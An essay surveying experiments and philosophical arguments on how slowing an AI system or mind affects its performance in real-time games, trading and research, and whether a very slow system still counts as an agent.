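| Live, 1.5 times faster | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Live, twice as fast | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of the six games when the games paused for each decision, and lost to it in all six when they kept running. In Snake, it averaged about 36 pieces of food per game with pauses and about 0.1 without them. The snake moves 1.5 times a second and GPT-6.1-sol typically took 14 seconds to respond, so the snake had moved about 21 squares by the time each decision took effect. Jev typically responded in a third of a second, half the time the snake takes to move one square.

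Comparing one model with itself under different clocks isolates the effect of speed better than comparing GPT-6.1-sol with Jev, because those two also differ in size, training and the form of their answers. When the model, starting positions, instructions and legal actions stay the same, any consistent difference must come from the pace of the game or from what the model reads about that pace. Switching from a paused to a live clock lowered GPT-6.1-sol's average score by 97% and Jev's by 52%.

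The tests with faster game clocks come closest to an experiment on slowing the model itself, since doubling the game's pace halves the model's relative speed. At double pace, Jev lost about half of its live score. GPT-6.1-sol lost almost nothing, because its score had almost no room to fall. An agent that is already too slow for a game scores roughly what a player who hardly touches the controls would, so slowing it further makes little difference.

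Results for individual games were less regular than the averages. Jev did slightly better in Tetris and River at 1.5 times the normal pace than at the normal pace, but this may be chance, since each game had only ten test tasks. In Bird, Jev scored about 7 whether or not the game paused for its decisions. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because the player chooses a whole schedule of flaps at once, which continues while the model works on its next decision. They didn't test this explanation separately. If it is right, an agent can reduce the effect of delay by committing to longer plans, as long as nothing unexpected happens before the plan runs out.

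Speed alone wasn't enough for a good score. The fastest model in the comparison, JevK5 4B, responded in a quarter of a second and averaged 7.4 under the live clock. Open-Jev-2B took 0.4 seconds and averaged 1.7, barely above GPT-6.1-sol's average. StartLux 27B had the highest average, 16.6, although it took 0.8 seconds and was one of the slower models of its kind. The smaller StartLux 4B responded about three times as fast and averaged 12.2.

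The two StartLux models also show that the best balance between speed and judgement varies from game to game. The larger model scored 33.1 against the smaller model's 7.9 in Tetris and 37.2 against 2.0 in Temple, but only 2.4 against 21.5 in Snake. Each move in Snake lasts 0.67 seconds, and the larger model typically needed 0.86, so most of its decisions arrived at least one move late. This delay may have outweighed the benefit of its better judgement.

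Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between quick decisions and successful play. Jev, Decision-2.0-Vega-27B and Qwen3.5-9B each chose correctly in 67.8% of single steps taken from recorded tasks. On whole tasks, most of them in environments that wait for the model to act, they succeeded 17.4%, 26.5% and 5.7% of the time, respectively, possibly because a mistake changes every situation that follows it.

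### Acting on outdated observations

Delay harms an agent partly by making it act on old information. Pan and colleagues distinguish between response latency, which is the time from an observation to the model's response, and action age, which is the time from the observation until the action takes effect. Action age can be longer because a response may have to wait for the game's next move. In one of their Snake games, turning left was safe at the time of the observation, but the model took 824 milliseconds to respond, and by then the snake had moved one square down. Turning left from the new square put the snake on a path to a deadly decoy, which it hit two moves after the observation.

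In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in three games: Snake, the road-crossing game Freeway, and Overcooked, in which the player cooks soup with a partner. They measured time in tokens. The game advances one step each time the model has written a set number of tokens, which they varied from 32,000 down to 4,000. If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

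A token clock measures only the model's speed relative to the world, so moving the model to a slower computer would slow both equally and leave the score unchanged. Cutting the allowance from 32,000 tokens per step to 4,000 has the same effect as slowing the model by a factor of eight, because the world takes eight steps in the time it used to take one.

Their planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length, to work out several moves before making any. Its average score was 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step, 0.77 with 16,000, 0.11 with 8,000 and 0.05 with 4,000. This drop is much less gradual than in the delay model. The first halving lowered the score by 0.15 and the second by 0.66, because an agent that usually finishes in time can tolerate some delay, while one that usually misses a step falls behind from then on. The token budget at which the score dropped also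 varied by game. In Snake the score had already fallen from 0.96 to 0.40 at 16,000 tokens, while in Overcooked it didn't fall until 8,000.

In one Snake game, the planning agent correctly worked out that going for the nearest food would lead it into a trap. But its reasoning was based on the board from two moves earlier, and the snake had kept moving by default while it reasoned. A second, reactive agent, which used the faster model DeepSeek-V3 to make a decision at every step, used the current board but went for the food and got trapped. The reactive agent averaged 0.39 at every level of time pressure, which was much worse than the planner when there was plenty of time but much better when time was short.

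When Wen and colleagues forced DeepSeek-R1 to stop after 4,000 tokens, it averaged 0.01, far below the model that never reasoned at length. In most cases it hadn't yet reached a decision. A procedure that produces its answer only at the end gains nothing from stopping early. The seven-step agent in the delay model does better because it has a useful result after every step.

AgileThinker, which runs a slow model and a fast one side by side, did better. The fast model sees the latest state of the game and can also read the slow model's unfinished reasoning. The combination averaged 0.90 under the lightest time pressure and 0.58 under the heaviest. But in Snake under the heaviest pressure, it scored 0.42, slightly less than the fast model alone. Reasoning about an earlier state of the game can help an agent that also sees the current one, but it isn't always worth the time it takes to read.

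Delay matters less when an agent can think in advance and turn the result into a fast routine that responds to new information. In another version of the experiment, DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs that chose each move from the current state of the game. In Freeway, where a simple search finds a safe path through the traffic, the programs scored 0.70 with 8,000 tokens per step, three times the planning agent's score. They did poorly in Snake, scoring no more than 0.23, because they looked only a few moves ahead.

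Pan and colleagues took this idea further by using GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher. Between games, it studied Jev's failures, tried out alternatives in paused copies of the game and wrote instructions, such as to keep an escape route open in Snake and not chase food into a dead end. Jev then played on its own at its usual speed. After two rounds of teaching, its average live score had risen from 13.5 to 24.2. The teacher took just as long to answer as before, but no game was running while it thought. In the first round, the instructions helped much more when the experimenters also let Jev practise with drafts of them at full speed, so advice developed in a paused game seems to need testing in live play.

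To check that tokens were a fair substitute for time, Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real clock. Running time rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of tokens. Even when the games advanced only one step every six minutes, the planning agent scored just 0.12 in Freeway, 0.04 in Snake and 0 in Overcooked.

### Learning under a clock

The agents in these tests had mostly learned in environments that paused until they acted. Schneider and colleagues asked how much of the loss in performance comes from that training and how much from slowness itself. They describe a loop in which the environment doesn't pause. The agent starts to reason, and the program waits a fixed interval. If the agent has produced an action by then, the program applies it. Otherwise the program records that no action came and advances the environment anyway. If the interval is long enough for the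 agent always to finish, this loop becomes the same as the ordinary one, where the environment pauses for each action.

They trained several copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to play Snake and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road. They also measured the interval in tokens, from 400 under the lightest pressure to 50 under the heaviest, again a factor of eight. One copy, trained only in the waiting loop, lost at least 97% of its reward on every task under the heaviest pressure.

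A second copy trained with a cap that forced it to answer before the world moved on. It lost 43% of its reward on the kinds of task it had trained on and 54% on a new kind. A third went through the full real-time training, in which it had to learn for itself when to act and when to go on thinking. It lost 18% and 31%. On a version of Frogger that none of them had trained on, where the frog has to cross the road and come back, they won the following percentages of games:

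| Tokens before the world moves on | Trained in a waiting world | Forced to answer in time | Full real-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2 | 97.2 | 94.6 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 27.8 | 91.8 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 27.3 | 88.3 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 69.3 |

The agents also failed in different ways. Schneider and colleagues call a failure a logic error when the agent's own move causes it, and a real-time error when the world causes it while the agent is doing nothing. The agent from the waiting world made no logic errors in these games. It lost only when a car hit the frog before the agent had decided what to do. This is less impressive under the heaviest time pressure, where it had little chance to make a wrong move, but even with 400 tokens it won half its games and still made no logic errors. The agent with the cap always moved in time, but with 50 tokens to think in, it moved into danger in 76%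 of games.

The third agent wrote tokens at the same rate as the others but had learned to use them differently. An extra test in Snake shows which parts of the training mattered. With 50 tokens per update, on the kinds of task it had practised, the agent trained in a world that waited for it earned 0.02 of the possible reward. Training in a world that didn't wait raised this to 0.55. Adding each new observation to the agent's notes while it was still reasoning, so that it no longer worked from an outdated board, raised it to 0.60. Adding observations this way helped much more with 200 tokens per update, raising the reward from 0.56 to 0.94.

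The remaining improvement, from 0.60 to 0.85, came from increasing the time pressure gradually. The agent began training with 1,600 tokens per update, and the experimenters reduced this in stages to 50. An agent trained at 50 from the start learned a worse strategy. If this holds more widely, a system that had always been too slow for its world would be limited both by its slowness and by having had less chance to learn to cope with it.

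These results support the main idea of bounded optimality, that an agent does best with a program suited to its speed. They also give reason not to judge slow systems by how a fast system's program performs when slowed. An eightfold loss of relative speed almost destroyed one agent's performance but reduced another's reward on familiar tasks by less than a fifth, though both had the same number of parameters and produced tokens equally fast. But training had changed the better agent's parameters, so it was no longer running its original computation. The agent that didn't adapt is therefore better evidence of what happens to the *same* mind when it slows down.

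### How far the games can be trusted

All these experiments use simple games with few possible actions. The players read descriptions of the game instead of watching it, which avoids the delay and mistakes that processing images would add. Schneider and colleagues tested a single small model, and their method of starting slowly works only in simulation because it requires control over the pace of the world. The scores are weak evidence of how well a particular model could drive a car or run a warehouse.

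The slowdowns are also tiny compared with those in the philosophical examples. The widest range in the token experiments was a factor of eight, against Dennett's factor of a million. But extrapolation is easy in games like these because performance reaches its floor so soon. At a thousandth of its speed, Jev would need more than five minutes for a decision in Snake, and the snake would have moved about 500 times by then, so Jev would do no better than a player who gave no input.

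A more serious limitation is that doing nothing is dangerous in the games. A snake that gets no instructions runs into a wall, and a frog that waits in the road gets hit. Many real tasks have a safer default, and their answers stay useful for longer. In the delay model, suppose a plan loses value at a rate of 10% a year, and an agent needs 24 steps of one second each to produce it. If the agent were slowed a thousandfold, it would take nearly seven hours, and the plan would lose less than 0.01% of its value. If it were slowed a millionfold, it would take 278 days, and the plan would keep about 93% of its value.

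## How far better thinking can make up for slower thinking

On RealtimeBench, a quick model outscored a more thoughtful one in every game when the clock kept running while they thought. But the thoughtful model's advantage in judgement was modest, and a system that thought far better than its rivals might do as well as they do while thinking more slowly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways an intelligent system could greatly surpass a human mind. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best on work they can divide. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines the third type, a quality superintelligence, as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent".

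Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence is an emulation, a detailed computer copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom estimates that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation would watch it fall for several hours, though a fall from one metre would seem to last only about 75 minutes. For a mind slowed by the same factor, a thought that used to take one second would take nearly three hours, so the cup would break long before the mind noticed it slipping.

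A single mind that reasoned better than any human, but a thousand times more slowly, would be too slow to meet Bostrom's definition of either speed or quality superintelligence. It might still solve problems that nobody else could. Answering a question for Edge in 2009, Bostrom suggested that better architecture and learning algorithms might matter even more than processing power.

### Whether speed and quality can be separated

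In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy of emulated people, or ems, who can run at different speeds. A kilo-em runs at a thousand times human speed and a milli-em at a thousandth. Hardware costs are roughly proportional to speed, so the money that pays for one em at human speed could instead pay for a thousand milli-ems. Together, the milli-ems could mark a thousand exam papers as quickly as the human-speed em could. But they would hardly be faster than a single milli-em at writing one long proof in which each line depends on the last.

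Turning Hanson's dial changes an em's speed but not its judgement, so speed and quality have separate mechanisms. Their effects are harder to tell apart. Participants in *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, pointed out that a faster search through designs can turn up a better design, and that running more trials of an experiment reduces the error rate. One participant suggested that the two can be distinguished because a 10% gain in speed helps with every problem by the same proportion, while a better method may make one problem much quicker to solve and do nothing for another.

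If a better thinker needs m times fewer steps than a weaker one to reach a result, it still finishes first as long as each of its steps takes less than m times as long. But m depends on the task. To sort a list of a million items, merge sort needs about 25,000 times fewer comparisons than bubble sort. For a list of ten, it needs at most 25 comparisons against bubble sort's 45, so m is less than two. Merge sort running on a machine a thousand times slower would therefore still finish the long list well before bubble sort, but it would take far longer on the short one.

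Better thinking makes up for any slowdown if there is no deadline and the weaker thinker would never reach the result. But it is no help if the deadline passes before the better thinker has completed a single step.

### The chimpanzee with a million years

People who doubt that speed can replace quality often argue that a chimpanzee wouldn't discover the theory of relativity even if it had a million years to think. A chimpanzee has no language or notation for recording a conclusion and building on it, so it would probably get no further in a million years than in one. If so, m is infinite for this task.

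Some of Einstein's advantage over the chimpanzee may come from culture, though. Humans with brains like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years without discovering relativity, and Einstein started from other people's mathematics and measurements. A human who grew up alone and without language might not discover it in a million years either. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the quality of an individual's thinking.

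A more theoretical reply starts from a note in Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 5* discusses. Humans can carry out the steps of a Turing machine by hand, so with enough time and paper a person could run any computation. If a superior mind is a computation, a person could run that too, and its only advantage over us would be speed. A chimpanzee can't follow a Turing machine's rules. On this view, any mind above a threshold somewhere between chimpanzees and humans can reach any result that a computer can.

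Some participants objected that humans make too many mistakes to simulate a Turing machine. Another answered that repetition could correct random errors. If a clerk gets one step in 20 wrong, and the errors are independent, she can do each step 25 times and take the majority answer, which makes her 25 times slower. The chance of even one wrong result in a billion steps is then about 4%, provided she counts the answers correctly.

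A person using a computer also needs the right program, and that requirement is harder to get around. One participant imagined giving an extremely fast computer to a monkey, which might want unlimited bananas but would have no idea how to use the machine to get them. People are better at choosing procedures, but they often fail too. In principle, a person could try every possible program, as long as she could recognise a solution. But there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible programs that are just 300 bits long, about the size of 37 characters of text.

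A person who ran a superior mind's program by hand would be like Searle in the Chinese room, and might understand nothing of the proof she had written out. She would have implemented the other mind very slowly without becoming any cleverer herself.

Even if a human could eventually compute anything that a better mind could, the human may need so many extra steps that no realistic gain in speed would make up for them. A better mind slowed a millionfold would keep most of its advantage over a rival that needed 10⁹⁰ attempts, provided its answer still came in time to be useful.

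### What thinking time buys in board games

Board games let us measure how thinking time trades off against skill. On the Elo scale that chess players use, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 70 points means an expected score of about 60%. In tests of chess programs, doubling the time per move has typically added 50 to 100 points, with smaller gains when the program already has plenty of time.

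In 1996, the psychologists Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon reported that Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played only about 100 points below his tournament rating when he faced around six strong opponents at once. If he had a sixth of his usual time for each move, he lost roughly 40 points per halving of his thinking time. This is only a rough estimate for people, since it comes from a few events and one exceptional player. Gobet and Simon took the result as evidence that much of a grandmaster's skill lies in recognising patterns, which takes far less time than calculating moves ahead.

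Under a fixed clock, a slower chess player searches less. A thousandfold slowdown halves the available steps about ten times, so at 70 rating points per halving, a program would lose 700 points and score about 2% against its original self. A program that examined every legal move would look only two moves less far ahead, counting each side's move separately, because a chess position has around 35 legal moves and 35² is 1,225.

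A player can also do more of its thinking before the game. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He found that ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much search during play. At that rate, a program slowed a thousandfold would need about 350 times as much training to play as well as before under the same time limit. If the slowed machine had to do the training itself, it would take about 350,000 times as long as the original training did.

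Jones used small boards and small networks, but a more recent result suggests that preparation can replace explicit search almost entirely. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to choose chess moves without looking ahead, using positions that the chess program Stockfish had already analysed. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It had in effect stored the results of Stockfish's search. The network still has to run once for every move, so however much it had learned, it would lose on time if a slowdown made one run take longer than the time allowed for the whole game.

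### A slowed model in StarCraft II

An early experiment on slowing a language model used StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and attack each other without taking turns. The experimenter, who in 2024 was exploring whether people could supervise advanced AI more easily if it ran slowly, used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model. Software described the game to it in text, and it replied with an assessment and a list of orders. When the game waited for its replies, it had won about half its games against a fairly hard built-in opponent. When the game kept running, it won none. The experimenter therefore switched to the weakest opponent and added increasing delays to the model's average response time of 6.15 seconds:

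| Added delay | Time per response | Wins in ten games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 seconds | 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 seconds | 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 seconds | 9 |
| 300% | 24.6 seconds | 7 |
| 400% | 30.8 seconds | 2 |
| 500% | 36.9 seconds | 0 |

The largest delay amounts to a sixfold slowdown. The drop from ten wins to none is much too large to be chance, but ten games per setting are too few to tell exactly where it happens. Seven wins in ten is compatible with a true winning rate from about 35% to 93%, and two wins with one from about 3% to 56%.

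The model's orders went into a queue, and the game carried them out one by one even if no new message came. This probably explains why doubling the response time did no visible harm, though the queue couldn't respond to an attack the model hadn't yet seen.

The model's output from one losing game suggests that some of its decisions were poor, although the experimenter thought they were all good and just came too late. Nearly 14 minutes in, with more than 12,000 units of minerals unspent, the model described the game as still in its early stage and counted its 32 workers as an army. It rightly called for more buildings to train soldiers, but four of its ten orders were for more workers. A better model might have built an army before it needed one and so tolerated more delay. But the same model won every game when it wasn't slowed down.

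### When a faster model does worse

The StarCraft experiment varied only speed. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also varied quality in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, using versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They also changed how many bits the computer used to store each number. Going from 16 bits to 8 makes a model much faster and hardly affects its answers, but going to 4 bits makes the answers much worse in exchange for a further gain in speed.

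In the trading test, the models started with $10,000 and traded Nvidia and Amazon shares in a simulation based on one day's prices. When a large enough gap opened between buying and selling prices, each model decided what to do, and those that answered sooner got better prices. In the other test, models fought each other in the video game *Street Fighter*, and Kang and colleagues rated them by their results. These are some of the scores:

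| Test | Parameters | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 14 billion | 1,302 ms | 17.2% gain |
| Trading | 14 billion | 801 ms | 23.1% gain |
| Trading | 7 billion | 619 ms | 3.3% loss |
| Trading | 7 billion | 394 ms | 12.9% loss |
| *Street Fighter* | 7 billion | 354 ms | Rating 2.33 |
| *Street Fighter* | 3 billion | 349 ms | Rating 0.25 |
| *Street Fighter* | 3 billion | 222 ms | Rating 2.19 |
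| *Street Fighter* | 1.5 billion | 142 ms | Rating −1.25 |

In *Street Fighter*, the model with 7 billion parameters did better than the one with 3 billion when both took about 350 milliseconds. When the smaller model answered in 222 milliseconds, the two were almost level, so the larger model's better judgement made up for being about 1.6 times slower. In the trading test, the largest model made money even at its slowest, while the medium one lost money despite answering more than three times as fast. Making the medium model faster increased its losses because its judgement was bad.

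Speed still helped the models whose judgement was good enough. The 8-bit version of the 3-billion-parameter model beat its slower 16-bit version in 72.5% of their fights. Storing some of its numbers in 4 bits cut its response time to 200 milliseconds and raised that win rate to 80%. Further compression worsened its judgement, and at 153 milliseconds it lost every fight. The speed gained beyond 200 milliseconds couldn't have helped, because the game carries out only about five actions a second.

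These estimates of how much slowness better thinking can offset apply only to the tests that produced them. Kang and colleagues set the rule for how prices worsened with delay, so they partly decided how much speed mattered. A 23% gain in a day is also very unusual in ordinary trading, and results from two shares on one day may not hold for others. Even so, the same family of models could make up for slowness in both tests, by a much larger factor in trading than in fighting.

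### Why faster thinking brings diminishing returns

A job usually involves more than thinking. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of it. If thinking takes up a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* uses the example of a three-hour shopping trip in which two hours go on riding to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the riding to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only 2.5 times faster. No vehicle could make it more than three times faster.

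Under Amdahl's law, faster thinking can save at most the time a job spends on thinking, but slower thinking can lengthen the job without limit. If thinking takes up a fraction p of the job's time and becomes k times slower, the whole job takes (1 − p) + pk times as long. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with one year of thinking and nine years of waiting for results. Thinkers a thousand times faster would develop it in nine years and about nine hours, while thinkers a thousand times slower would need 1,009 years. Slowness does little harm only if thinking was a very small part of the job. If the project needed only one day of thought in ten years, the slow thinkers would add less than three years, and even less if they could think while the patients took the drug.

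*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* applies Amdahl's law to a room from a Japanese cartoon, where a year passes inside for each day outside. Programmers could go in and come out the next day with a year's work, but someone would still have to test it outside. Nobody could run a clinical trial from inside. Even with an internet connection, a web page that normally loads in one second would take more than six minutes inside the room. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the writer Kevin Kelly makes the same objection to the idea that faster thought would greatly accelerate progress.

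Physical limits add to the problem. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), notes that light travels only about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a very fast computer has to be small. Dividing a problem among many processors helps only up to a point, because the longest chain of dependent steps sets a minimum time. A camera also collects less light per picture when it takes pictures faster. One that collects 1,000 particles of light per picture at 100 pictures a second would collect only one per picture at 100,000 a second. And if a robot's arm takes a tenth of a second to respond, a processor running at a billion cycles a second has to wait 100 million cycles.

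Sandberg also argues that a decision can't sensibly be made before the information it needs arrives, however fast the computer is. Many tasks therefore have a threshold speed, above which extra speed adds little. An airbag's controller has 15 to 30 milliseconds after a crash begins to decide whether to inflate it. Electronics could do this in the early 1970s, and since then faster chips have mostly made the decision more sophisticated. A system that drops below its threshold may fail suddenly. For example, a helmsman can react so late that each correction makes the boat swing further.

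### Choosing work that doesn't wait

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* argues that fast thinkers would respond to these limits by looking for quicker tests, running many at once, or realising that old observations already contained the answer. Its main example is general relativity, which astronomers tested during the solar eclipse of 1919. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't, so a careful thinker had good reason to accept it before the eclipse. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber* adds that an emulation could switch to another task while it waited, or slow itself down if it had nothing useful to do.

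This is a good reply to the claim that fast thinking is worthless when you have to wait for results, but better thinking doesn't remove every delay. A researcher can work out which drug to test by thinking harder, but she can't always work out what it will do to patients after ten years. Some of the time saved also depends on already knowing enough about the subject to tell which tests are unnecessary.

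Slow thinkers can also choose work that suits their speed. To a researcher slowed a thousandfold, a year-long trial would seem to take less than nine hours, so she would rarely be short of data. Or she could work on old mathematical problems, which don't change while she thinks, though someone else might solve them first. Sandberg reports Bostrom's suggestion that the value of a discovery is the value of having the answer sooner than we otherwise would. By that measure, if Einstein had thought four times more slowly and another physicist had published general relativity first, Einstein's version would have been of very little use, even if it was just as brilliant.

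A slow thinker can also prepare for events that will happen too fast for it to respond. As *Superintelligence 5* points out, a chain of shops may spend months deciding how to handle theft so that an employee at the door can react to a thief at once. Sandberg describes a similar arrangement in empires, where the capital gave power to local governors because an army sent from the centre might arrive after the rebels had dug in. This kind of delegation works only for challenges that the planners foresaw or that their subordinates can handle without them.

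### Contests that punish slowness most

A contest with a fixed deadline leaves some room for slowness, because a thinker only has to finish in time, however quickly anyone else thinks. Sandberg gives the flight time of a nuclear missile as about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington and about five between Islamabad and Delhi. Leaders who needed four minutes to interpret a warning could take up to seven times as long in the first case and still finish before the missile landed, but in the second they could hardly slow down.

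When the prize goes to whoever acts first, even a tiny delay can be decisive. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage in financial trading is worth between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. A human trader might understand the companies better than any program and still be too slow to get the bargains. He warns that such contests can reward speed at the expense of quality and safety. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber* likewise concludes that its imaginary room would be most valuable to rivals competing for a single prize, such as hedge funds.

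Slowness is most damaging when a rival can act repeatedly between the slower side's moves and the harm is permanent. The slower side then has to foresee a series of attacks, each of which can depend on how the last one went, while the faster side only has to respond to the current situation. In ordinary chess, a grandmaster can give a beginner far more thinking time and still win, because they take turns. If the beginner could make ten moves for each of hers, she would lose her king before making her first move.

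## Whether a very slow system is still an agent

A system slowed a million times would be too slow to respond to almost everything that happens around it, like a grandmaster who loses her king before she can move. The grandmaster has lost the game, but she still had a plan and was trying to carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. By this definition, something can be an agent even if it hardly ever succeeds, or if it isn't acting at the moment, such as someone asleep. But philosophers disagree about what the capacity consists of, and slowness matters more on some accounts than on others.

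A system that negotiates by letter for a town's share of a river might take 15 minutes to read an offer and write a reply. Slowed by a factor of a million, it would take 28.5 years. If the council upstream kept every offer open and answered each letter within a day, the two sides would reach the same agreement after ten letters, but it would take about 285 years instead of about ten days.

Now suppose the negotiator deals with officials who retire or die, and whose offers lapse after a year. In that year it does as much thinking as it did in 32 seconds at its original pace. Each of its replies goes to an official it has never dealt with, more than 27 years after the offer lapsed.

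### Beliefs, intentions and plans

According to the theory that grew out of the philosopher Donald Davidson's work, a movement is an action if the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. The theory sets no time limit, and the negotiator's wish for water and its belief about the offer cause the letter whether this takes minutes or decades. Someone who denies that a program could have beliefs, as Searle does, will say that the negotiator is not an agent at any speed.

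Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, also gives a reason to count the letters as actions when nobody is left to receive them. In his example, a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Her killing the king is the same action as her moving her hand, described by its result, and "the rest is up to nature". Likewise, the negotiator has finished acting once it posts its letter. We can describe what it did as accepting the offer only if the offer still stands when the letter arrives, but even if the offer has lapsed, the negotiator intentionally wrote a letter and tried to accept. It doesn't need to know whether it is succeeding, just as Davidson's man who presses hard to make ten carbon copies may be making them intentionally without knowing that he is.

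For letters, then, slowing takes away only the chance of success. It does more damage to movements that need correcting along the way. Davidson describes an officer who presses a button to order tea but fires a torpedo that sinks a battleship. The officer sank the ship, though not intentionally. If a wave had thrown him against the button, sinking the ship wouldn't have been his action at all. If a woman slowed a million times leaned forward to take a step, she would hit the ground about a second later, long before she could move her foot. Leaning would be her action, but falling would be more like being thrown by the wave. If events around her happened at ordinary speed, she would control very little of what her body did.

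In Michael Bratman's account, an agent needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires. He argues that intentions have a separate role because they settle a question in advance and shape later decisions. Someone who intends to visit Rome in May stops debating where to go and starts working out how to get there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman later added that full agency involves policies about which desires to treat as reasons, and that these policies help make someone the same agent over time. The slowed negotiator can form such intentions and policies and act on them if its partners wait. For example, it can decide to discuss price only after securing a minimum flow, and keep to that decision for 285 years.

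If its partners don't wait, planning is much less useful. An intention saves an agent from deciding everything afresh, but a negotiator that meets a new official and new terms at every step has to start again each time. It also can't work out the details of a plan for next spring, because it gets only 24 seconds of thought in nine months. It might do better with a conditional plan, such as an offer to pay whoever holds the rights when the letter arrives, at a price tied to that year's harvest. The slowed negotiator can therefore still plan, but fewer plans are worth making. If everything a plan concerns changed before its second step, the negotiator might form intentions that never influence a later decision, and it would be a planning agent only in the sense that it could plan if the world changed more slowly.

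### Prediction and self-maintenance

Dennett's intentional stance means predicting what something will do by assuming it has certain beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them. On his view, it is right to treat something as an agent if such predictions work. The council can predict that the negotiator will refuse anything below a minimum flow, without knowing how the negotiator works inside. Slowing the negotiator delays the test of this prediction but doesn't make it less accurate.

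The intentional stance also works after the negotiator's partners have gone, as long as the observer ascribes outdated beliefs to the negotiator. A historian who finds a generous offer from 1998 in the archives can predict that a letter accepting it will arrive in 2026. By this standard, slowing doesn't change the negotiator's agency, even though it ruins the negotiations. But if the same slow program were steering a robot through traffic, an observer could predict the robot's movements better from its weight and the speed of the cars that hit it than from its goals. Dennett's argument about fast thinking concerned the control of a body, which may be why he could deny that the slow twin is a mind without giving up the intentional stance.

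The strictest account of agency, in *Defining Agency* by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, sets three conditions and mentions neither beliefs nor predictions. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, actively cause changes in how it interacts with them, and make those changes according to its own norms. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions because it builds its own membrane, drives its own movement and stays alive by doing so. Someone with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they aren't actions because they serve no norm of hers. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten benefits, but the mother is the agent because she does the warming.

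A gliding bird counts as acting even though the wind supplies nearly all the energy, because small movements of its wings change where the wind takes it. Barandiaran and colleagues add that an agent needs to make such changes only at certain times. These points support the view that a very slow system can be an agent, since it might also act rarely and let faster processes supply the energy.

The parts of a self-maintaining system, such as a cell, break down unless the rest of the system repairs them, so slowing the repairs can destroy it. Suppose a cell loses 1% of its membrane every hour and can replace up to 5%. If only the repairs slowed, the cell could survive a fivefold slowdown, but any further slowing would make it gradually fall apart. If the losses slowed by the same factor as the repairs, it would survive any slowdown. A bacterium slowed a million times in an ordinary pond would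 decay or be eaten before it had turned towards its food, so the slowdown would end its agency by destroying it.

The negotiator may never have been an agent in this sense. If engineers maintain it and the town sets its goals, it doesn't produce its own separateness or its own norms. Barandiaran and colleagues say the same about many robots. But suppose the negotiator sells some of the water it wins to pay for its own electricity and repairs. Its letters then help to sustain the processes that write them. It can last indefinitely if its partners and creditors all wait, but otherwise its deals fail, its bills go unpaid and it stops permanently.

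### Plants

Some real agents may already be very slow by human standards. Everyday language is little help in identifying them because people use the language of agency so widely. Alvarez and Hyman note in *Agents and Their Actions* that people speak of animals and plants as agents, and even say that oxygen rusts iron. A bean seedling on a windowsill is a better test. It bends towards the light over several hours because the cells on its shaded side grow longer than those on its bright side.

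Davidson would deny that the seedling acts, because he thought only creatures with language have beliefs. Its slowness is irrelevant, since a plant that bent in a second would also lack beliefs. Without beliefs, the seedling also has no plans in Bratman's sense. An observer can predict its movements by supposing that it wants light, but the rule about shaded cells predicts them equally well. Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, can count the seedling as an agent, since it builds its own body and changes its growth in ways that keep it alive.

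The seedling is slow compared with us but not compared with the sun, which takes about half a day to cross the sky. If the seedling were slowed by a factor of a million, a three-hour bend would take about 340 years, and the plant would starve. So plants show, at least on the minimal account, that an agent can be slow in absolute terms, but not that it can be slow relative to the events its life depends on.

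### Groups that take years to decide

Constitutional amendments provide real cases like the negotiator's letters. In 1789, the United States Congress sent the states an amendment that delays any change in its members' pay until after the next election. The proposal had no deadline, and enough states had approved it by 1992, 202 years later. Congress sent out the Equal Rights Amendment in 1972 with a deadline that it later extended to 1982. By then 35 states had approved it, three fewer than necessary. Three more did so between 2017 and 2020, but the national archivist declined to publish it as part of the Constitution. The late legislatures acted as deliberately as the early ones, but their votes came after the deadline, much as the negotiator's letters did.

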